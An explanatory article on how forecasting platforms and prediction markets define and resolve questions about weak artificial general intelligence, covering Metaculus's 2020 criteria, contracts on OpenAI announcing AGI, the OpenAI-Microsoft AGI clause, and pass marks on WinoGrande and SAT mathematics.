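# Defining Weak Artificial General Intelligence for Forecasting Questions

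## What a weak AGI forecasting question is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess. A weak AGI forecasting question asks when a modest version of AGI will first arrive, meaning a single AI system with broad abilities at roughly the level of an ordinary person. People answer with probabilities, and a website combines their answers and scores each forecaster once the event has happened. One such question has run since January 2020 on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and had drawn about 1,700 forecasters by late 2025. Because the site can only score forecasts against a definite outcome, the question's author had to replace general intelligence with tests that a named system either passes or fails.

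### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question has a title, which is the line most people read, and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that settle the question. Forecasters call this settling "resolution", and the resolver is the person, panel or procedure that decides whether events have met the criteria. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract because forecasters, by taking part, agree to be scored under them. A background section usually gives context, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

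The closing date is the last time anyone can change a forecast. The resolution date listed with it is often a guess, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, because nobody knows in advance when an event will occur. For the 2020 weak AGI question, both dates are 1 January 2200, so there is effectively no deadline.

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a single probability and a "when" question with probabilities over a range of dates, for example 10% before 2028 and 40% before 2032. Metaculus combines the individual forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and reports a community median, which is the date before which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening.

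Metaculus resolves some questions without an answer. It marks a question Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. Since April 2023, it has used a separate label, Annulled, when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

The scoring rule has to make honesty pay, and the obvious rule does not. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability given to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tries this on the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest forecast, 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5%, which the forecaster knows to be wrong, earns 0.80. Metaculus therefore builds its scores on a logarithm:

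score = ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Now the honest forecast of the die averages −0.45 and the false one −0.54. Metaculus rescales this score into a "Baseline score", on which a forecast of 50% scores 0 and complete certainty that proves correct scores 100. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and forecasts 80% can expect +28 points. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the expected score to +21, because the rare misses lose so many points. A "Peer score" compares each forecaster's log score with everyone else's.

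For a date question, the formula uses the forecast's probability density on the day the event occurred, which measures how much the forecaster concentrated probability around that day. A forecaster who concentrates probability on the wrong decade scores badly, but Metaculus limits the loss by mixing a small amount of uniform probability into every forecast.

Metaculus averages a score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled closing, and counts any time left after an early resolution as zero. A question that opened in 2020, closes in 2200 and resolves in 2030 would therefore average ten years of real scores with 170 years of zeros, so people presumably keep forecasting weak AGI for reasons other than points.

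### What forecasters stake, and who decides

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome. If a share that pays $1 when the event happens trades at 50 cents, its price implies a 50% chance, and a trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Metaculus is not a prediction market. Its users risk only their track record, although some tournaments pay cash prizes. Only its administrators can resolve a question.

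Manifold runs such markets with play money called mana, which users cannot turn into cash. It tried real-money betting from September 2024 until 28 March 2025, according to the page *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anyone can open a market, and whoever opens it also resolves it, using personal judgement where the criteria allow it. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances.

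People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. On Polymarket, a winning token pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to dispute it. If someone disputes that proposal and then a second one, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that the company itself determines each result from the contract's terms and the information source they name. Kalshi also operates under the rules of a US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

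Prediction market traders can profit before an event is decided. Built In's *What is Kalshi* gives the example of someone who buys a contract at $0.40 and sells it at $0.60. A market on a distant event can therefore reward a good guess about where opinion is heading, whereas Metaculus scores a forecast only once the outcome is known.

### Why nobody can score "AGI" as it stands

A forecasting platform could not resolve the question "When will AGI arrive?" without defining AGI, because the term has several rival meanings. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* collects some of them. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. OpenAI's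 charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, while some computer scientists have argued that large language models already have it.

Metaculus recommends checking whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether a question's criteria had been met. It credits this test to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. OpenAI's wording fails the test because a clairvoyant who could see every office and factory in 2035 would still have to ask how much work counts as "most", whether plumbing is included, and whether a machine outperforms a person if it does the job better at ten times the price.

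An operational definition answers such questions in advance by specifying which observations settle whether the term applies, so that "good at mathematics" becomes a stated score on a stated exam. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists ambiguous terms first among the ways a question can fail, and gives "AGI" as an example. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind partly operationalized the term by grading systems on what they can do, using a scale that runs up to "Superhuman". But as Scientific American notes, their paper does not specify which tasks to use, or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. A resolver would have to make those choices alone to apply the scale.

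A weak AGI has to meet a lower standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, which is based on comparison with the human workforce. It needs only to do a range of unrelated tasks about as well as an ordinary educated person. When Leong (2023) reported Metaculus' forecasts in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, the commenter David Mathers warned readers that the platform's definitions do not require a system that can automate all labour or scientific research.

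### The 2020 weak AGI question

Anthony (2020) opened the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020. Metaculus lists no surname, but the author is presumably Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded the platform. He hoped that Metaculus forecasters could narrow the enormous range of expert estimates, according to the question's background section, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces along with the criteria. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later.

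To count, one system must be able to do all of the following:

- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- **Language:** score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
- **Mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, working from images of the pages.
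- **Video game:** learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The author describes all four tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". This is the level the tests are supposed to represent, and the phrase is the closest thing in the text to a definition of "weakly general". It is not a pass mark, since each test has its own.

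The single-system requirement prevents a company from putting four specialist programs behind a menu and calling the result a weak AGI. The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or identify objects on the screen while it plays a game.

The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly describes the successful system. Proof can be a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. This conflicts with Metaculus' current guidelines, which let only the platform's administrators decide.

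The qualifier "weak" was added later. In October 2020, a commenter on *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (Linch, 2020) quoted the same four tests as the definition of "an artificial general intelligence", with no qualifier. The commenter said the criteria were quite different from what people normally mean by AGI, and wondered how many forecasters had read them. An old web address for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system". By March 2023 the wording had changed to "weakly general", but the four tests were the same. The new wording was an improvement by Metaculus' own standards, since its approval checklist has moderators check whether a headline overstates or understates the criteria.

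In August 2020 Metaculus opened a stronger AGI question. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, its tests include assembling a scale model car and holding a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. The machine must do things that "at least some humans" can do, a higher standard than the typical graduate used in the 2020 weak AGI question.

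### Letter and spirit

Two neighbours bet on whether it will rain on Saturday, and agree to go by the rain gauge at the airport to avoid an argument. On Saturday a shower drenches both their gardens but misses the airport. It did not rain by the letter of the bet, which is what the agreed words literally say, but it did by the spirit of the bet, which is what the neighbours wanted to know. If they had bet only on "rain", the shower would have settled the matter, but a few drops on a windscreen would have started an argument.

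Both problems occur in real forecasts. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and the bet went to an arbiter. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved No because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

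Metaculus follows the written text whenever it can, because careful readers should all have been predicting the same thing. *Systematizing epistemics* argues that intent should decide when the wording is ambiguous. That would have helped in the restaurant case but not in the missile case, where the wording was clear. Such cases are not isolated. One commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* writes that on Metaculus a fairly clear common-sense answer quite often loses to a technicality, and recalls a Kalshi market on debt in which many traders lost real money.

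The gap is wider for AGI because people also disagree about the spirit. In the discussion under Leong's post, one reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft's researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Erich Grunewald replied that people were really forecasting the question's resolution criteria, not weak AGI. Mathers similarly thought the benchmarks mattered little in themselves and stood in for abilities that people do care about. Manifold has a market on this mismatch, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which resolves based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that settles the stronger question an AGI. It stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", on very little trading.

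A weak AGI question can leave the decision to people who understand the idea, but its resolution then depends on their judgment. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that the milestone had been reached. A trader objected that such experts are biased and that the market needed a proper definition. A question like this may never resolve, because the experts can keep disagreeing for as long as the market stays open. But a definition precise enough to resolve the question may measure the wrong thing, since a system could do most of a graduate's job and still fail because it never learned an Atari game.

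## Choosing what will count as evidence

Question writers have to pick an observable event to stand in for weak AGI, and so far they have used four kinds: a company announces that it has built AGI, experts agree that someone has, AI changes work or the economy in a stated way, or a system passes a test of ability, as in the 2020 weak AGI question. The choice largely determines who controls the answer. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI began to speak of "the AGI era", which gave traders a chance to see how well an announcement works as a criterion.

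### A company's announcement

Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI. The contract resolves Yes if the company or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence", whether or not the claim is true. If OpenAI built such a system and kept it secret, the contract would resolve No.

Relying on a company's announcement makes the resolver's job easy, because reading a press release takes no expertise in AI. But it lets the company decide the outcome, and the company may want to speak early to sell a product or keep quiet to avoid regulators' attention. Its staff will also know about an announcement before anyone else. In late 2025 The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. By June 2026 people had traded only about $78,000 on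 the Polymarket contract, which is too little to influence OpenAI's publicity but enough for an employee to make some money.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI is shorter. According to the copy in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, it pays out if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" before a deadline, and the outcome must be "verified from OpenAI". Kalshi has also offered a contract on whether any company will announce AGI.

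Traders did not expect an announcement soon. The Information found that prices on the two sites implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would make one in 2026. In early June 2026, the Polymarket price still implied 12%, according to ClearMarket's tracking page, *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* At one point before the September launch, Kalshi's prices implied a 15% chance by the end of 2026 and a 44% chance by the end of 2029.

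### Testing the contracts on September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed a press briefing with the line quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and added that "it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

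A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He had been no more definite before the launch, when he told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

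He did say more plainly, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes this remark alongside one by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Neither man defined AGI or specified a test for it.

Whether these statements satisfy Polymarket's contract depends on its separate clauses. One requires the speaker to be "OpenAI or an official representative of the company". OpenAI's president, speaking to reporters at the company's own launch, surely qualifies. Huang does not, because he runs one of OpenAI's suppliers.

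The speaker must also announce something. Brockman presented his view as a personal one, and Axios reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not make a formal declaration when a reporter gave him the chance. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, which is not a claim to AGI. A trader holding Yes shares could reply that the contract does not require a formal announcement, and that a company's president cannot easily speak as a private person while promoting its new product.

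The announcement must be that OpenAI "has created" AGI, and most of Brockman's remarks don't meet this requirement. When he says "It might be about this model," he is guessing at a judgment that other people will make later. If the next model turns out to be the first to cross the threshold, OpenAI had not yet created AGI in September. The exception is "I do think we're there," which describes AGI as already achieved.

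The contract requires OpenAI to have created "an artificial general intelligence" but does not define the term. "Welcome to the AGI era" does not meet that requirement by itself, because it describes an era rather than a system. But the missing definition also helps the Yes side, because nobody can object that Astra falls short of the contract's standard. Siegler complained that AGI had become a marketing term, but a marketing claim would be enough under this contract if OpenAI made it clearly.

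The contract's primary source is "official information from OpenAI", but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. The opening of the launch post pointed towards No, while the headlines gave more support to Yes. In Live Science's headline, OpenAI claimed that the AGI era had begun, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* was similar. ClearMarket lists the contract as having several sources and no rule for choosing between them if they conflict.

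On a careful reading, the remarks narrowly fail to meet the contract's terms, because no official speaker announced on the company's behalf that it had created an AGI. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI would be even harder to resolve as Yes, since its wording doesn't mention representatives or press reports. A contract on any company would let more speakers count, but Huang's statement would probably still fail because he did not claim that Nvidia had built an AGI.

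How the two platforms treated the statements is unclear. No ruling from either platform has been found, nor any prices from after the launch. The deadline for the 2026 contracts is 31 December. If they are still open, OpenAI could settle the dispute before then with one clear statement.

### The judgement of experts

A question writer who distrusts companies can rely on experts instead. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required that the achievement be "agreed upon by industry experts". Its creator took the idea from the 2020 weak AGI question, whose community median was then 18 October 2025, but did not adopt that question's four tests as the standard.

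A market like this measures professional opinion. Its great advantage is that experts can consider things the question's author never thought of. One trader remarked that language models were doing surprisingly well on tests but struggling in actual use. An expert can weigh both facts, while an exam measures only test performance.

The hard part is choosing the experts. The trader who thought industry experts were biased compared asking them about AGI to asking car salesmen how good the car is. Brockman and Huang are industry experts in the ordinary sense. A market that counts their opinions as evidence has much the same weakness as one that resolves on an announcement.

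The creator's clarifications added that, for the market to resolve Yes, a majority of industry experts had to agree with the creator that some system qualified. There was no list of experts and no poll, and the creator promised to use "common sense" to judge whether a consensus existed. If these conditions weren't met by the time the market closed, it would resolve No.

The market's creator also bet in it. They expected AI to qualify as weak AGI by the deadline, but bet on No because they doubted that the experts would recognise it. The creator therefore had a stake in a ruling that depended on their own reading of expert opinion. The ruling could still have been fair, but other traders had to forecast that reading as well as the progress of AI. The market's price was 29% at one point, and nobody could tell from that figure whether traders doubted that AI would qualify or that the experts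 would recognise it.

A question's author can partly fix this by naming the experts and setting the voting rules in advance. Independent academics would have less to gain from a Yes resolution than company staff, though they may have public positions to defend. The experts may still disagree about what AGI means.

### An effect on work

Some authors prefer to use employers' spending as evidence. The creator of a Manifold market on the year AI will reach human level at mental work based it on the "drop-in remote worker". This idea, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes an AI that a company could hire much as it would hire a new remote employee. The creator had watched AI learn to do things that once seemed to require AGI, such as explaining jokes, and wanted a market that would not resolve Yes "on a technicality".

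The rules therefore include price and speed. An AI that costs more than hiring a person at market rates and also works more slowly does not count. A slower but much cheaper AI might count if it "commonly" makes sense to use it instead of hiring someone. The creator also declined to rely on company statements, saying "we won't just believe Sam Altman or whoever" (Altman is OpenAI's chief executive).

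This kind of criterion measures whether AI is useful enough to replace people, which is a large part of why anyone cares when AGI arrives. No single company controls the outcome, because thousands of employers would have to change whom they hire.

But employers decide whom to hire for many reasons besides ability. A bank may keep a human adviser because the law requires one, and a call centre may replace good staff with worse software because the software is cheap. To address the first problem, the remote-worker market's creator suggested ignoring jobs that people keep for legal or public-relations reasons. A resolver would then have to find out why managers hired whom they did. Adoption also takes time, so a market that depends on companies reorganising their offices could resolve years after the first capable system appeared.

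The creator had not settled how many jobs would have to be affected, and asked people not to trade until the rules were clearer. The creator noted that AI might first outcompete the cheapest and least skilled remote workers, and that perhaps AGI should mean outcompeting the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country. That test is harder than the one in the 2020 question, even though both refer to educated people, because a system can match a graduate on an exam and still be a poor employee.

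One participant posted rules drafted by Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7. Among other things, they would require a qualifying AI to complete at least 90% of its assigned tasks and work in at least three fields, such as customer support and data analysis. These thresholds would make the market easier to resolve. They would also turn it into a test of ability, because a laboratory could run the whole assessment without any employer hiring the AI.

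### A test of ability

The 2020 weak AGI question requires performances anyone could watch, such as mastering an Atari game after "less than 100 hours" of play. The stronger AGI question also requires exam scores. According to a summary in a comment on the remote-worker market, a system must score at least 75% on each part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and average 90% overall. It must also score 90% at the first attempt on APPS, a set of programming problems.

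Test-based criteria measure what a system can do under stated conditions. Two people marking the same exam independently should reach the same score without needing a theory of intelligence. The question writer has most of the control because they choose the tests, and whoever runs the tests has the rest.

Sometimes nobody runs the required tests. A participant in the remote-worker discussion suspected that existing models could already pass a long conversation test if someone trained them for it, and asked whether anyone had tried. The market's creator was inclined not to count a system until it had met the explicit criteria. That rule is reasonable, but the market may then record when somebody ran a test, which could be well after a system was able to pass it.

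AGI Society compared the Astra model's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that some of the abilities they covered had not been tested directly. Astra's high benchmark scores did not settle whether it was AGI, because no test for AGI is generally accepted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. A forecasting question could use that rule almost unchanged, though someone would still have to organise the ten tests.

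Companies can also influence test results without cheating. Once they know what a test contains, they can train for it, so that the score rises faster than the ability it was supposed to measure. They also choose which results to publish. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, even though OpenAI defines AGI by that kind of work. A forecasting question that relied on GDPval would have had no score to use that day.

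The 2020 question accepts ability test results or a developer's credible statement that a system could pass the tests. Brockman's remarks would not have been enough, because he didn't claim that Astra could pass the four named tests. But a company that wanted to settle the question could make that claim without publicly showing its system playing *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

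OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake on the meaning of AGI than any forecaster. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. The public definition of AGI came from OpenAI's charter, and it is too vague for a contract to depend on.

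A later agreement used a financial test instead. According to press reports that Willison cites, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but a company might earn $100 billion from a popular narrow product, or build a general system and earn little because its rivals had built one too. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so the two companies could have disagreed about whether a system qualified before it had earned the money.

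In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, which is presumably why they wanted outsiders to check.

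OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the test on 27 April 2026. According to matching statements from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft also keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Neither statement mentions AGI, but analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both interpret the wording about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman's answer to the reporter in September supports their interpretation.

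The companies removed the problem by replacing AGI with calendar dates. That doesn't work for a forecasting question, because forecasters are trying to predict the date AGI will arrive.

The change also made an announcement weaker evidence of a real advance, even though the wording of Polymarket's contract stayed the same. Before April, a declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel and could have ended large payments, so OpenAI had reason to choose its words carefully. By September, its president could talk about the AGI era at a product launch without any such consequence. Traders do not seem to have expected more announcements as a result, since the contract's price in June was close to where it had been in late 2025.

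### How the four kinds compare

For weak AGI, a test of ability is probably the best starting point, because the term describes what a system can do. A system may have broad ability at an ordinary human level before any employer trusts it with a job or any company calls it AGI. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above, and careful drafting can improve most of them.

| Kind of criterion | Clarity | Resistance to manipulation | Closeness to the idea of weak AGI |
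|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | High for a formal declaration, low for remarks like Brockman's | Low: the company decides what to say and when | Low: a false claim counts and a secret success does not |
| Expert judgement | Low, unless the author names the experts and the voting rule | Medium if the experts are independent, low if they sell AI | Potentially high: experts can consider the whole system |
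| Effect on work or the economy | Medium: people can count jobs or profits, but the causes are hard to establish | Fairly high if it depends on many employers | Medium: it demands more than weak AGI and may come years later |
| Test of ability | High, if the author states the score and the conditions | Medium: developers can train for a known test and choose what to publish | Medium to high, depending on how well the tests represent broad ability |

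## Setting pass marks on language and mathematics exams

The 2020 weak AGI question sets pass marks of 90% on its pronoun test and the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics. AI systems have since scored above both marks, but the date they first did so depends on details that Anthony left open.

### A pronoun that seems to need common sense

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", readers understand "it" as the trophy. If the last word is "small" instead, they understand "it" as the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so readers seem to rely on knowing that big things don't fit into small containers. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

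Because the sentences come in pairs with different answers, a program that uses a simple trick, such as always picking the noun nearest the pronoun, will get one right and the other wrong. It scores 50%, no better than guessing. Question writers also have to avoid word associations that give away the answer. For example, they can't use "The racecar zoomed past the school bus because it was going so fast," since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text.

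Good schemas take a long time to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. Researchers held only one contest, in 2016, and the best of six systems got 58% on a set of pronoun problems. In 2019, before the Metaculus question opened, a language model scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. This is presumably why the criterion asks for a "robust version" and gives WinoGrande as an example.

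### How WinoGrande's authors removed the easy questions

In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues investigated whether language models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. They paid online workers to write new pairs of questions, at 40 cents a pair, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 passed.

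Human checkers can catch an obvious clue in a single question, such as the link between a racing car and speed, but they are bad at noticing a pattern spread across thousands of questions. In one pair of questions, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The program must decide whether "them" means the balls or the blocks. It can answer by matching "loved" with "exciting" and "ignored" with "dull", without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

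The researchers wrote a filtering procedure called AfLite to find such questions:

1. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning.
2. The procedure trains 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the answers from those numbers alone.
3. Each classifier then predicts the answers to questions it did not train on.
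4. The procedure deletes the 500 questions that the classifiers answered correctly most often, as long as they were right at least 75% of the time.
5. It repeats these steps until fewer than 500 questions qualify for deletion or too few remain to train on.

This left 12,282 questions, including a test set of 1,767 whose answers the researchers kept private. Their best model scored 79.1% on the test set, and people scored 94.0%. A 90% pass mark was therefore well above what models could score in 2019 and slightly below the human score.

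But the human score is the majority vote of three workers on each question, and a majority is usually more accurate than its members. If three people each score 85% and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right about 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same confusing sentences wrong, which makes voting less helpful, so the individual workers probably scored above 85%, though some may have scored below 90%. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show that Anthony's typical graduate, working alone, would pass this test.

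### When systems passed 90%

The UNICORN system scored about 91% on WinoGrande in 2021, roughly a year after the question opened. Its developers had trained it on WinoGrande's practice questions and related common-sense tests. The criterion doesn't forbid this, but Kocijan and colleagues see no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas, because the test was meant for programs already claimed to have a broader ability. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would lead to clever techniques for this one kind of sentence but no real understanding. Davis and his co-authors, who include another of the challenge's creators, concluded in 2022 that Hofstadter had been right.

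General-purpose models took longer to pass. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5% and notes that it is unclear which set of WinoGrande questions such published scores refer to. A leading general model had passed by late 2025, possibly earlier. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) presents an Estonian translation of the test and, for comparison, reports several models' scores on the English original, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%.

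| System | Year | Score | Preparation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 79.1% | Training on about 41,000 WinoGrande questions | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 77.7% | No special training | Kocijan and colleagues |
| UNICORN | 2021 | About 91% | Training on WinoGrande and related tests | Kocijan and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 87.5% | A few examples in the prompt | Gevers and colleagues |
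| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 94.7% | Three examples, default reasoning | Ojastu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 89.6% | Three examples, minimal reasoning | Ojastu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 83.5% | Three examples, reasoning switched off | Ojastu and colleagues |

The GPT-5 result is a poor guide to what the model could do, because the researchers turned off its ability to reason before answering. The criterion doesn't cover such settings. A resolver could use the best published score, but would then have to wait for someone to publish a run under favourable conditions.

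The laboratories do not appear to report WinoGrande scores for their current models, and may never do so. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has archived the version of its leaderboard that included the test. Claude's passing score came from language researchers in Tartu who needed a baseline. A question that accepted only developers' own results could have missed that score, so the question's author should say whether outsiders may run the test.

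### What faulty questions do to a 90% mark

The Estonian team had to read every question closely to translate the test set, and found that 89 of the 1,767 (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four large open models averaged 56.5% on these questions, close to guessing, and about 81% on most of the others. Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of the 1,267 questions in a separate WinoGrande set, some for bad grammar and some because they could be answered by simple word association. Kocijan and colleagues quote one question about whether a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths were square.

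A 5% error rate in the exam questions matters a great deal when the pass mark is 90%. A system needs 1,591 correct answers to pass, so it can make at most 176 mistakes. A perfect reader who has to guess on the 89 faulty questions will get about 45 of them wrong, using up about a quarter of the allowed mistakes. If the answer key is wrong on all 89, a perfect reader will use up about half. With a pass mark of 70%, a system could make 530 mistakes, and the faulty questions could use up at most about a sixth of that allowance.

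The score a system really needs on the sound questions is:

required score = (0.90 − f × g) / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of faulty questions and g is the system's score on them. If f is 5%, a system that guesses on the faulty questions needs 92% on the rest to pass. A system that answers the faulty questions sensibly, but is marked wrong on all of them because the answer key is wrong, needs 95%. A system that has memorised the key, including its mistakes, needs only 89.5%, so the errors make the test easier for a system that has seen the answers.

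Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the pass mark by about eight questions. If it did no better than guessing on the 89 faulty questions, it got nearly 92% of the others right and would have passed a version of the test without the faulty ones.

Not every missed question is due to a flaw in the test, though. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an attempt to relabel parts of fifteen old tests, including the original Winograd set, carefully enough to make a perfect score possible. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, still failed one basic pronoun question. Even after the Estonian team had repaired its translation, two of its members who independently answered every question scored 95% and 92%. One marked 22 questions as undecidable and the other marked 106, but only eight questions were marked by both.

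Tests that don't involve pronouns have the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited six physics tests and traced 63% of the apparent model errors they checked to faults in the tests. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on choosing the right meaning of a word, argues that a test on which models exceed 90% should report how often its human markers agree and how well people can do. For a forecasting question, the simplest protection is to set the pass mark further below the human score, perhaps at 85%. Alternatively, reviewers could remove faulty test questions before anyone runs a model, so that nobody can choose the removals to suit a result.

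### The SAT mark and the images

To meet the SAT criterion, a system must score at least as high as the 75th percentile of students who took the exam in the same year. Anthony notes that this was a score of 600 in 2016, on a scale from 200 to 800. Because the criterion is a percentile, the required score can change from year to year.

A pass mark set at a percentile rises when an exam becomes easier, because the students' scores rise too. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) tested GPT-4 on SAT mathematics sections from a series of past years, found that it did better on the later ones, and concluded that the exam had become less demanding. But a percentile also depends on who takes the exam. If a state began requiring every pupil to sit the SAT, including those with no plans for college, the score at the 75th percentile could fall even if the questions stayed the same. An absolute mark such as WinoGrande's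 90% avoids that problem but can't adjust for difficulty.

The criterion calls for an exam from "circa-2015-2020", which stops a later redesign from changing the test. But the SAT changed format within that range, in 2016, when its mathematics section went from 54 questions to 58.

The system must also work "using just images of the exam pages". It has to read the printed text, recognise small exponents and fractions, match each diagram to its question, and read values off graphs before it can do any mathematics. In January 2020 the best-known language models accepted only text, so this requirement added a vision test that they could not attempt.

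GPT-4 scored well above the required 600. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores of 700 without image input and 710 with it, at about the 89th and 91st percentiles. OpenAI found that 7% of the questions had appeared in the training data, but excluding them lowered the estimated scores only to 690 and 700. A system had therefore passed the mathematical part of the criterion by March 2023.

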